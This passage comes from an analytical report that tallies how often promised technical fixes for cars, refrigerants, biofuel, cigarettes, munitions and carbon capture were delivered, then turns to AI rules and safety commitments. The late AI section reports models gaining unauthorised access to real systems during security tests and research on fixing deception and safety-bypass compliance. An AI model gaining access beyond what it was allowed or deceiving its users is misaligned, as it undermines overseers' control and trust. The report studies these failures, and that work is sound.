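The two laws also differed in how much choice they left. Lee and colleagues distinguish a performance standard, which sets a result and lets companies choose how to reach it, from a technology standard, which names the method. Car makers could adjust the engine, fit a converter or design a different engine, as Honda did. The biofuel law depended on one technology because it named a type of fuel. Refiners could not meet the cellulosic requirement with another cleaner alternative, even one that worked better. The law also set a quota for using a fix rather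 than directly limiting the harm from petrol, which makes it a somewhat different kind of rule from the other two.

### Cigarettes

Tobacco companies began selling filter cigarettes widely in the 1950s, as evidence grew that smoking causes lung cancer. They then introduced brands with low "tar", the sticky residue that contains many of the cancer-causing substances in smoke. Weinberg admired the filter as a technical fix.

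Health officials partly supported the idea of a less harmful cigarette. The US Public Health Service said in 1966 that lower tar and nicotine probably meant less harm. The National Cancer Institute spent about a decade, starting in 1968, trying to help develop a less hazardous cigarette. In 1981 the surgeon general advised people who could not quit to switch to lower-tar brands, as long as they did not smoke more or change how they smoked.

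This was reasonable advice at the time. Heavier smokers have higher rates of lung cancer, so cutting the dose of tar should have helped. But officials did not know what dose people were getting. They relied on a smoking machine that the Federal Trade Commission had adopted in 1967. It took a 35-millilitre puff lasting two seconds, once a minute, from every brand.

People smoke differently from machines because they are addicted to nicotine. If a cigarette supplies less of it, they tend to take bigger or more frequent puffs and inhale more deeply until they get roughly their usual amount. This behavior, which researchers call compensation, also makes them take in more tar.

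The design of the cigarettes made compensation easy. Manufacturers put rings of tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. If half of each puff is air, the machine's 35-millilitre puff contains only 17.5 millilitres of smoke, and the measured tar falls by about half. A smoker can get the original amount back by taking a 70-millilitre puff or by covering the holes, which the machine left open. David Burns, the senior scientific editor of the National Cancer Institute's review, told CancerNetwork that the holes sit exactly where smokers can block them with their lips or fingers.

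The machine gave consistent results, but few people smoked in the way it simulated. Like the official tests of bomblets, the trial left out conditions that mattered in use. In this case, those conditions included the behavior of smokers, who had a strong reason to undo the fix.

In 1999 the US health secretary asked for a review of how machine readings related to disease, which the National Cancer Institute published as *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001). It found that low-yield cigarettes had not significantly reduced the risk of disease, and that they might be partly responsible for increased lung cancer among long-term smokers who switched to them. Smokers could take in as much tar and nicotine as before, or more, while believing they were safer. The institute's *Low-Tar Cigarettes* reported that the evidence showed no benefit to public health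 from fifty years of changes in cigarette design.

The question had been hard to settle because people who choose a low-tar brand may differ from other smokers in how long they have smoked, how many cigarettes they smoke and how worried they are about their health. Some earlier studies had found lower cancer rates among people who smoked filter cigarettes. After allowing for such differences and for compensation, the reviewers were not convinced that the design changes had helped.

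The researchers also had access to about 33 million pages of tobacco company files. They concluded that the companies had deliberately designed cigarettes that gave low machine readings for tar and nicotine but let smokers take in more, and that low-tar brands were part of a plan to keep and attract customers. A cigarette that really delivered less nicotine might have made it easier for customers to quit.

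It is less clear that low-tar cigarettes postponed any particular law. Congress required warning labels in 1965 and banned broadcast advertising from 1971, but no federal agency could regulate the contents of cigarettes until a 2009 law allowed it. The industry's political influence alone might have caused that delay. The evidence is stronger for individual smokers, because a product that seems safer gives a worried smoker an alternative to quitting. The 2009 law also stopped companies from describing cigarettes as "light", "low" or "mild" without permission, eight years after the institute's review.

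### Does a binding limit make a fix more likely?

In the table, "delivered" means that the fix reached wide use and removed most of the harm it was meant to remove.

| | Fix delivered | Fix not delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Limit first | Catalytic converters, although the full limits came five or more years late; CFC substitutes, although some caused new harm | Cellulosic biofuel, at about 4% of the target for 2022 |
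| Fix first | None of the four cases | Low-tar cigarettes, which did well in machine tests only |

Two successes out of three, compared with none out of one, would not prove much even in a random sample. And cars and refrigerants are famous partly because they went well.

The history within each case is more informative because it shows how the same companies acted with and without a strict limit. Car makers knew by 1957 that converters were promising but put none on mass-produced cars until after the 1970 law. CFC producers abandoned their substitutes around 1981 and returned to them when a limit looked likely. In both cases, the fix raised costs and gave individual buyers little benefit. A company that adopted it alone would have risked losing customers, but a limit on every producer removed that risk.

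But another explanation for the successes is that legislators tend to pass a strict limit only when they can see a fix coming. The limit would then get credit for technology that was about to arrive anyway. Acid rain fits this explanation quite well, since power companies had scrubbers long before Congress capped their sulphur emissions in 1990.

It has some support in the other cases, too. California had certified three converters six years before the Clean Air Act of 1970. Chemists had known of HCFCs and HFCs since the 1930s, and Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise that DuPont had already identified promising substitutes when it came out in favour of a treaty. The company could also expect to profit, because CFCs had become a cheap commodity with poor margins, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and favour companies with strong research departments. Economists have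 a more general reason to be suspicious of successful treaties, since countries most readily sign the ones that cost them little.

Dugoua tested one version of this argument, that companies had secretly developed CFC substitutes before 1987 and were waiting for a treaty to create a market. If so, they should have rushed to patent the substitutes before competitors did, and patents should have jumped as soon as the treaty was signed, then levelled off. Instead, patents rose gradually over several years, as one would expect if the companies were still developing the substitutes. The chemicals were known, but nobody had finished testing them for toxicity, learned to make them cheaply in bulk or redesigned the equipment that would use them.

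Her test does not show that the treaty was independent of the technology. She acknowledges that governments chose the 1987 target because industry thought it was feasible. She argues that a modest but binding first limit made companies invest, which lowered the expected cost of a stricter limit and made it easier for governments to agree on one. On this account, governments acted partly because a fix was fairly near, and their action helped push companies to finish it.

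The car standards were more ambitious. More than a year after the law passed, only one of EPA's 500 test cars met the limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. But engineers still knew roughly what kind of device they needed, so neither case shows that a law can produce a technology when nobody has a good idea how it would work.

The biofuel mandate shows that legislators can also be wrong about how near a fix is. In January 2006 President George W. Bush set a goal of making cellulosic ethanol "practical and competitive within six years", and Congress passed the mandate's targets the following year. Despite this confidence, cellulosic fuel did not succeed. The greatest difference from the successful fixes for cars and refrigerants was probably scale. Car makers had to add a part to a product they already made, and DuPont had to replace one family of chemicals with a closely related one.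 The biofuel companies had to build hundreds of plants of a new type and find a supply of crop waste for each.

Regulators did better when some company stood to gain from proving that the limit was achievable. Engelhard wanted to sell catalysts, Honda and Volvo wanted to sell cars, and DuPont wanted a market for its new refrigerants. Officials could use these companies' products and forecasts as evidence against claims that a limit was impossible. Cellulosic producers had the same incentive but could not make enough fuel to prove their point. Cigarette makers had little reason to prove that their fix failed, and for more than thirty years the official test did not require them to find out whether it did.

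## How often were promised fixes delivered overall?

Enough time has passed to judge twelve promises of a technical fix, from bomblets to refrigerants. The table scores each one on the four questions from the start of the report.

| Fix | Promised result and date | Built by then? | Target met in tests? | Target met in use? | Did the restriction follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M85 bomblet | Under 1% duds, already in production | Yes | Disputed (0.74% to 2.3%) | No (about 10% at three sites) | Yes for treaty members, not for Israel |
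| Replacements for old US cluster munitions | Under 1% duds by the end of 2018 | No | Disputed (claimed for one weapon) | No full replacement to judge | No, cancelled in 2017 |
| US self-destructing mines | 1 in 10,000 fails to self-destruct, already in production | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| US alternatives to antipersonnel mines | Ready by 2006 | No, part came later | No clear target | No clear target | No |
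| Cleaner coal burning to reduce acid rain | Test projects from 1987, no target | Partly | No target | Disputed | Yes, in 1990 |
| European carbon capture plants | Up to 12 by 2015 | No | None built | None built | No, dropped in 2009 |
| Carbon capture at British power plants | Added later, no date | No | None built | None built | Yes for coal, no for gas |
| Gorgon carbon storage | 80% stored over any five years | No, three years late | No separate trial | No | No, gas production continued |
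| Cleaner cars | 90% cuts by 1975 and 1976 | Partly | Yes, by 1976 | Yes, five or more years late | Yes, late |
| CFC substitutes | On sale in volume by about 1991 | Yes | Yes | Disputed (good for ozone, some bad for climate) | Yes |
| Cellulosic fuel | 16 billion gallons in 2022 | No | No separate trial | No (about 4%) | No, repeatedly waived |
| Low-tar cigarettes | Less disease, no date | Yes | Yes, on a smoking machine | No | Not until 2009 |

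The table leaves out the American rule under which power plants were expected to capture 90% of their carbon dioxide by 2032, because the government repealed it before the deadline. Gorgon is the only individual carbon capture plant in the table. It is included because Western Australia made carbon dioxide storage a condition of approving the gas project.

Five rows contain a disputed entry. The evidence conflicts on whether the failure rates of the M85 in tests and the Pentagon's CBU-105 stayed under 1%. If the contractor's count in Kuwait was roughly right, the self-destructing mines missed the Pentagon's own figure by a wide margin, but they may well have met the looser limit in the Amended Mines Protocol. The clean coal programme had no target, and the verdict on the CFC substitutes depends on whether their effect on the climate counts against them.

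### What counts as delivery?

By the strictest count, one fix in 12 was delivered: only the CFC substitutes met their target in use and on time. Cars met theirs late, and including them makes two in 12. Eight pass under a much looser standard, which requires only that some version of the fix came into use and improved matters at all. These include cellulosic fuel, at 4% of its target. The four that fail are the replacement cluster munitions, the European and British capture plants, and low-tar cigarettes.

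The delivery rate also depends on what is counted. The table lists Europe's twelve missing plants as one broken promise. Abdulla and colleagues instead counted each project, and found that companies had built 20 of 39 documented capture projects in the United States. Kazlou and colleagues found that companies worldwide had built only 12% of the capture capacity they planned.

Green hydrogen, made by splitting water with renewable electricity, has a similar record. Odenweller and Ueckerdt's *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* tracked 190 projects and found that developers finished only 7% of the capacity announced for 2023 on schedule. IT:U's *Hydrogen project evaluation* puts the figure at 4% in more recent data. Some of the late plants may still open, so these figures measure on-time completion more than eventual completion.

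Capacity is the right measure for a government that needs a certain amount of carbon dioxide stored underground by 2030, but counting promises is better for judging whether to believe the next minister or company that offers a fix.

### One estimate, and how far it moves

If *s* out of *n* past cases succeeded, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next one succeeds as (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the sample, so that a handful of cases can't produce an estimate of 0% or 100%.

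Two of the 12 promises eventually met their target in use. The rule therefore gives (2 + 1) / (12 + 2), or 21%.

The estimate rises to 5/14, or 36%, if the self-destructing mines count as a success for meeting the treaty's limit and the clean coal programme counts as one for producing better scrubbers and burners. It falls to 1/14, or 7%, if those two remain failures, the cars fail for being late and the CFC substitutes fail for warming the climate. Both readings are defensible, and each changes the score of only two cases.

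| Scoring | Successes out of 12 | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Target met in use and on time | 1 | 14% |
| Target met in use eventually | 2 | 21% |
| Same, with mines and clean coal moved to success | 4 | 36% |
| Same, with cars and CFC substitutes moved to failure | 0 | 7% |
| Any improvement in use | 8 | 64% |

Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if nobody disputed the count of two, and the 12 were a random sample of all such promises, which they are not, the same method would give a 95% range of about 5% to 45%.

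### Which promises get counted

These cases make the delivery rate look too low, because fixes that work quietly attract less study. King and colleagues dug for M85s because governments were negotiating a ban, and Congress's auditors examined the mines because of a dispute over American policy. People also stop thinking of a working fix as a promise. Few car buyers today think of the catalytic converter as a commitment that the industry once said it could not meet.

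Failures can also go unnoticed, so the bias could be in either direction. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a study of 1,041 companies that had set themselves emissions targets for 2020. The researchers found outcomes for 721 companies, 88 of which had missed their targets. The other 320 had stopped mentioning theirs. The success rate is 88% among companies that reported a result, but would be 61% if all the companies that went silent had failed. According to Lu (2025), the media covered only three of the 88 known failures.

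The 12 cases are also not fully independent. The US defence department made three of the promises, and three others depended on carbon capture. If the department underfunds one replacement, it may well underfund the next. If each of these groups counts as one case, there are two successes out of eight, and Laplace's rule gives a 30% chance of success.

Abdulla and colleagues object that earlier studies of carbon capture looked at only the most visible projects. To avoid hand-picking, they set out to cover every American project and left out only those with too few documents. A visible failure such as Kemper therefore counts no more than an obscure ethanol plant. Two people scored each project separately and then discussed their scores. The sample covers only one technology in one country, but readers can see what it leaves out.

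The aviation industry's climate targets are closer to promises made in place of restrictions. Possible's *Missed Targets* assessed every public climate target that the industry had set itself since 2000. Of more than 50, the industry had missed, abandoned or forgotten all but one, an unambitious easyJet target for 2015. The targets concerned fuel efficiency and alternative fuels, and Possible says that the industry used them to lobby successfully against limits on its growth. Possible is a charity that campaigns for a tax on frequent flyers, so it had an interest in a low score. It also had to make many judgments, because the industry's definitions were unclear and its reporting was inconsistent, as *Aviation's climate 'unicorns' never show up* (Frost, 2022) reports. Still, the gap between one success in more than 50 targets and 61% is too large for definitions alone to explain. Companies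 that set their own targets can choose easy ones, whereas airlines had promised fuels that hardly anyone was making.

### How often do technology forecasts come true?

Studies of technology forecasts offer an independent check because most of the forecasters were not trying to head off a law. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what later happened. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel judged 100 innovations that two futurists had said in 1967 were very likely to arrive by 2000.

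Two later studies used a stricter test. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, and Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, counted a forecast as correct if the event happened and the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period, or three years for a ten-year forecast. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, asked ten senior US Army scientists to assess forecasts from the 1990s about the year 2020.

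| Study | Technology forecasts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wise | Predictions from 1890 to 1940 | Less than half |
| *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* | 100 | Less than half |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | 38% to 39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 128, all at least ten years ahead | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 76% |

Kott and Perconti's much higher figure comes largely from an easier test. They counted a technology as available if a fully tested prototype existed in any developed country, a company was selling it, or someone was using it, even experimentally. They gave partial credit and removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made". They also published in 2018, two years before the forecasts' target date. Almost every fix in the table of promises would pass this test. Israel had the M85 in production, a Canadian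 coal plant was capturing carbon dioxide by 2014, and shops sold low-tar cigarettes.

Kott and Perconti's result is still useful because it suggests that experts are quite good at foreseeing what engineers will be able to build. It is harder to predict whether armies or companies will deploy a technology in quantity, and whether it will work outside a trial. Kott and Perconti deliberately left out deployment because it depends on politics and markets, but anyone deciding whether to postpone a limit has to consider it.

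Accuracy also varied by type of technology. In the same study, forecasts about sensing, communication and command systems scored 87%, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour scored 65%. About 80% of the 1967 forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half of those in other fields. Albright attributes this difference to the cost of computing, which was already falling steadily and so was easier to extrapolate. Most of the fixes in the table are physical devices or plants.

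In Mullins's sample, which also covered subjects such as population and energy, forecasts that extended a measured trend were right in 38 of 80 cases, compared with 10 of 61 for those based on expert opinion. A promise that engineers will solve a problem by a certain year is usually more like expert opinion than a measured trend.

These samples also have gaps. Mullins could verify only 435 of 761 usable forecasts. Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that commissioned Mullins's study, found only a few studies of long-range forecasting accuracy in its review *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, and thought all of them had serious limitations.

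### What large projects add

Planners of railways and dams can correct optimistic forecasts with a method called reference class forecasting. They work out how far similar past projects ended up from their original estimates, then adjust the new estimate to match. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) traces the method's first use in practice to 2004, when the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi applied it to British transport projects. In an example from *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), investors in a railway who accept a 50% risk of going over budget should add 40% to the planners' estimate, which would raise an estimate of £1 billion to £1.4 billion.

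Flyvbjerg has since collected data on more than 16,000 projects. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports that 91.5% of them went over budget, over schedule or both. In Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), Flyvbjerg's co-author says that just under half of projects come in on budget, 8.5% come in on budget and on time, and 0.5% also deliver the promised benefits. The success rate falls almost a hundredfold as the standard gets stricter, a steeper drop than the one from eight in 12 to one in 12.

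Average cost overruns differ enormously between types of project. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compared final costs with budgets for 11,011 projects of 23 types. Solar farms went over budget by an average of 1%, defence projects by 52% and nuclear waste stores by 233%. The real overruns may be larger, because organisations that keep and share good records are probably better managed than most.

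Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute much of the difference to modularity. A solar farm consists of one small unit repeated many times, while a nuclear plant is largely made to order. This explanation fits some of the promised fixes. Car makers could add the same converter to millions of cars, but each capture plant had to suit its own boiler, fuel and local geology. Modularity does not explain the problems with the M85, which its maker produced by the million. Mass production makes it easier to build something on budget, but the M85's problems appeared when soldiers fired it.

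The choice of reference class can matter more than the arithmetic. Kazlou and colleagues' forecast for carbon capture, for example, nearly doubled when they switched to early American nuclear plants as the comparison. When a technology has no history, planners have to use the records of other kinds of projects. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes how Britain's fusion programme combines fission plants, large physics laboratories, space missions and transport projects, because nobody has built a fusion power plant. A mixture like this is better than no comparison, but its average depends heavily on which projects planners include.

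### Did the people making the promise do worse than outsiders?

Mullins's technology forecasts are a rough comparison, because most of the dated promises also had to come true within a set number of years. If promised fixes also succeeded 37% of the time, a random set of 12 would include at most one success only about 3% of the time. That probability rises to 14% if the defence cases are counted as a single case and the carbon capture cases as another, and some of the promises had no date at all. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that promised fixes did worse than the forecasts.

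Some insiders have forecast relatively well. NASA correctly predicted developments in its own field in 19 of 28 cases in one report and 15 of 37 in another, both better than the average for technology in Mullins's sample. Wise found that specific expertise made no difference to accuracy.

Forecasters' interests seem to matter more than their expertise, and can bias a forecast in either direction. *Comparison of EPA and Other Estimates of Mobile Source Rule Costs* (Anderson and Sherwood, 2002) compared what different groups expected American vehicle and fuel rules to cost with the price changes that followed. All the estimates tended to be too high, but those from EPA, the regulator, were the closest. There is at least one counterexample, a study published by NADA, the American car dealers' association, which found that EPA had underestimated the cost of truck emission controls for 2004 to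 2010 by a factor of two to five. NADA used the finding to argue against new fuel economy rules, so it also had a stake in the answer.

The historical cases show much the same pattern. Organisations tend to say that a fix is close when they want to avoid a limit, as the Pentagon did with cluster munitions, and far away when they face a limit that requires the fix, as General Motors did with the three-way converter. DuPont made its fairly accurate forecast for CFC substitutes when it no longer opposed a limit.

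Independent estimators may do better, although the evidence is patchy. *The Accuracy of Independent Estimates of the Procurement Costs of Major Systems* (McNicol, Tyson and colleagues, 2006) examined 63 Pentagon programmes but could find the necessary data for only 25. According to IDA, the research institute that published the study, the independent cost estimate was reasonably accurate in 18 of those. The other seven included both overestimates and underestimates, as one would hope from estimators with no stake in the result. But data from the 38 missing programmes could change these findings, and the study tested forecasts of cost, not of how well the weapons would perform.

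### What would settle the rate

Promised fixes probably seldom met their stated target in actual use by the promised date. This holds under every reasonable way of scoring the 12 cases, and the record of large projects also supports it. It is also fairly clear that most fixes brought some improvement. The cases don't support a single delivery rate, because reasonable estimates range from under 10% to over a third, even before accounting for how the cases were chosen.

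Adding more famous examples would not help much. A better sample would start with records from before anyone knew the outcome, such as every hearing or consultation in which somebody opposed a limit by pointing to a coming fix. Researchers would record who made each promise, the target and date as the speaker gave them, and whether a binding limit was already in force. They would decide what counts as success before looking up what happened. They would keep the promises that later vanished, and calculate the delivery rate with and without them. With 200 promises and a true rate of 20%, the 95% range would shrink to roughly 15% to 26%, narrow enough to compare one industry or kind of fix with another.

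## Which AI restrictions are waiting for a technical fix, and what has arrived?

Several AI rules and promises now depend on technical work that nobody has finished. Their terms are already on record, so anyone can track them before most of the outcomes are known.

Rules and voluntary promises need to be treated separately because when lawmakers postpone a rule, every company it covers gets more time, while a developer's promise binds only that developer, which can usually change it. Many such promises also never included a restriction to delay. The table gives scores for six cases as of December 2026.

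| Case | Fix ready by the promised date? | Target met in tests? | Target met in use? | Did the restriction follow? | Was a restriction postponed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk AI | No, technical standards were late | Not applicable | Not applicable | Due in 2027 and 2028 | Yes |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | No date promised | No agreed target | No agreed target | No, talks continue to 2028 | Yes, but probably for other reasons |
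| OpenAI's plan to align superintelligence | Due in July 2027, but the team closed in 2024 | No stated test | Too early | None attached | No |
| Anthropic's interpretability goal | Due in 2027 | No stated measure | Too early | None attached | No specific one |
| Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse | Yes, in May 2025 | Mostly | Unknown | Not needed | No |
| Anthropic's safeguards for more capable models | No date, largely undefined | None to test | None to judge | No, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment | Yes, a self-imposed one |

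### Europe's rules for high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places some of its heaviest duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems. These systems include stand-alone programs, such as software that ranks job applicants, and parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. The makers have to manage risks, keep technical records, let people oversee the system and make it suitably accurate.

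The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 29 June, national governments gave final approval to an amendment that delays them, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026). The amendment, usually called the Digital Omnibus, gives stand-alone systems another 16 months, until 2 December 2027. It gives systems inside products another year, until 2 August 2028.

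Unfinished technical standards were a central reason for the delay. The act sets its duties in general terms, so a company that must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy still doesn't know which test to run or what score to aim for. Standards supply those details, and a company that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they missed that date. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to ensure that standards and guidelines are available before the duties begin. *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, adds that businesses were worried about the August 2026 date because so much of this material was missing.

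Supporters of the delay also had a commercial argument. According to ComplexDiscovery, Arba Kokalari, who helped steer the amendment through the European Parliament, presented it as a way to keep technology companies in Europe. That argument for simplifying the act would have applied even if every standard had been ready.

The Commission's first proposal, from November 2025, tied the delay to the standards. The duties for stand-alone systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and the duties for products twelve months after. The 2027 and 2028 dates were only the latest the duties could start. The legal news service Out-Law reports that Parliament and national governments made them fixed start dates instead, hoping that this would be clearer. The Pentagon did the reverse in 2017, when it replaced a fixed deadline for its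 old cluster munitions with a condition.

The new dates therefore apply even if the standards are late again. A company without a standard will still have to meet the act's requirements, though it may find it harder to prove that it has. The fixed dates also prevent the duties from starting early. Under the Commission's plan, if everything had been ready on 1 January 2027, the duties for stand-alone systems would have started on 1 July, five months sooner than under the final law.

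Lawmakers could move the dates again. They approved this delay only about five weeks before the duties were due to begin, so companies have some reason to doubt the next deadline. But another delay would need the agreement of Parliament and national governments, which is much harder to get than a new departmental memo.

This is the clearest postponement of the six cases, because the duties were already law and would have applied in August 2026 without the amendment. The delay may also have a lasting effect, because a later start probably exempts more systems. The act generally exempts those already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design.

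However, the standards differ from a technical fix like a self-destructing bomblet. A standard can describe how to check whether a company's hiring software is accurate, but engineers still have to make the software accurate. Nobody will know how well the standards work until companies have to use them.

The same amendment banned AI systems that make certain sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. Lawmakers could describe the forbidden use directly, so they did not need to wait for an agreed measure of accuracy.

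### Better technology or a treaty on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where negotiations on cluster munitions collapsed in 2011.

The case for relying on better technology is that more capable weapons could help soldiers obey the laws of war, which require them to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) set it out in five parts. New technology could:

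- make munitions destroy or disable themselves;
- help commanders notice civilians;
- predict the effects of an attack;
- automate the finding and striking of targets;
- reduce the need for soldiers to fire back at once in self-defence.

The paper concludes that governments should encourage innovation "rather than trying to stigmatize or ban" the technology. Stephen Mull had opened his offer on cluster munitions with a similar argument ten years earlier. The United States submitted the paper four months after the Pentagon dropped its own deadline for more reliable bomblets. The paper cites the CBU-105 cluster bomb as an example of technology that protects civilians, despite evidence from Yemen against the bomb's claimed failure rate.

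Some of the paper's other evidence is stronger. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam over seven years before destroying it with a handful of laser-guided bombs. More accurate weapons can also carry smaller warheads. One missile then in development was meant to put a 10-pound warhead within a metre of its target.

But in many of these examples, a person had already chosen the target. Laser-guided bombs show that machines can hit a chosen bridge more accurately, but not that they can tell a soldier from a farmer. The paper's defensive example, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and shells, comes closer to an autonomous weapon, but its targets are much easier to classify than people.

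The think tank CNAS had made a related argument in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), that banning weapons because of the current state of technology makes little sense when the technology may improve. It pointed to the sensors that help self-driving cars avoid pedestrians. This is a reasonable objection to a permanent ban based only on today's defects, but a much weaker reason to permit a weapon before the improvement arrives. A treaty could allow for progress by exempting weapons that meet stated conditions, as the Dublin treaty does.

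The United States repeated its five-part list in a 2020 statement, *Agenda item 5(d)*, and suggested that the CCW's expert group start by listing examples of the benefits. Neither document includes a date or level of performance that would settle the argument, so the argument cannot be judged as a promise.

Governments that want a treaty reply that existing laws of war were not written for machines that make targeting decisions, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. He would also prohibit any whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Engineers might one day make such weapons predictable enough, but no improvement in accuracy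 would resolve the objection to machines choosing which people to kill.

The expert group's chair told a United Nations (2026) preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, including a set of elements for a possible agreement. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 of the CCW's 128 members. That is just over half of the membership, but the CCW makes decisions by consensus.

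At a conference in Geneva that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening treaty negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and said that existing law already covered the weapons. On 21 November the conference settled for two more years of expert talks, in 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an agreement. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

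ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called the result of the talks a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might see it less favourably. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start in 2026. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

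Governments meeting in Geneva postponed a proposed restriction on autonomous weapons. The promise of better technology probably had little influence on that decision, because the reported American and Russian objections were mostly about law and procedure. Both countries also want more freedom to develop these weapons, according to ABC News. They would have wanted it even if nobody had claimed that autonomy could save civilians.

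### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

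OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months into the plan and within days of both leaders leaving. It moved the remaining staff into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised 20%.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI has not formally missed the deadline for its technical goal. But it closed the organisation it had created for this work, and apparently did not supply the promised resources. An outsider could have noticed both problems three years before the deadline, which is a good reason to track a promise's budget and staff as well as its date.

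No restriction depended on this plan. OpenAI had not said it would stop building more capable models if the team failed, and it did not ask a government to delay a rule until the team finished. The announcement may have reassured lawmakers in a year when many were considering AI rules, but that doesn't show they gave up a particular limit.

Part of the team's method has since worked elsewhere. OpenAI had hoped to build an AI system that could do alignment research, then speed up the work with large amounts of computing power. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested a narrower version in a programme run by Anthropic, a rival developer. AI agents built with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with attempts to bypass safety rules.

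Each agent worked on one failure at a time. It searched the scientific literature, proposed a training method, and trained another model for about half an hour on a single chip. It then tested that model on safety benchmarks and tried to improve the method without making the model much less capable.

The researchers measured how much of the gap between a model's original safety score and a perfect score each method closed. For example, if training raises a model's score from 60 to 80 out of 100, the method has closed half of the gap. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had trained.

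Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods did better. The result is impressive, but it compares the agents' best work with what people could do in one working day.

These measured gains in alignment training held up beyond the original tests. But the researchers chose failures that public benchmarks can already measure. They contrast these with problems where people cannot easily tell whether an AI system's work is right, which is much of what makes superintelligence hard to align. A method that scores well on deception benchmarks may help with those problems, but the experiment did not test that.

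Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also reports serious failures outside such experiments. It describes three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and another in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, so the incidents are evidence about the models' own behaviour but not about how often those safeguards fail. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

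Methods that help align current models may not work on future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about later systems.

### Interpretability by 2027

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside an AI model. Developers train a model as a network of billions of numbers rather than programming its behaviour line by line, and even they often cannot explain why it gives a particular answer.

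In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was more cautious about an "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced systems, which he would "bet strongly" on arriving within five to ten years.

At the time, Anthropic had found more than 30 million "features", or patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so the researchers had probably found at most 3% of them. Anthropic had also run an exercise in which one team hid a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

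A later tool has helped with the safety review of a real product. The tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), is a pair of AI models trained together. One turns activations, the numbers inside a language model as it runs, into a written description. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the more information the description must contain.

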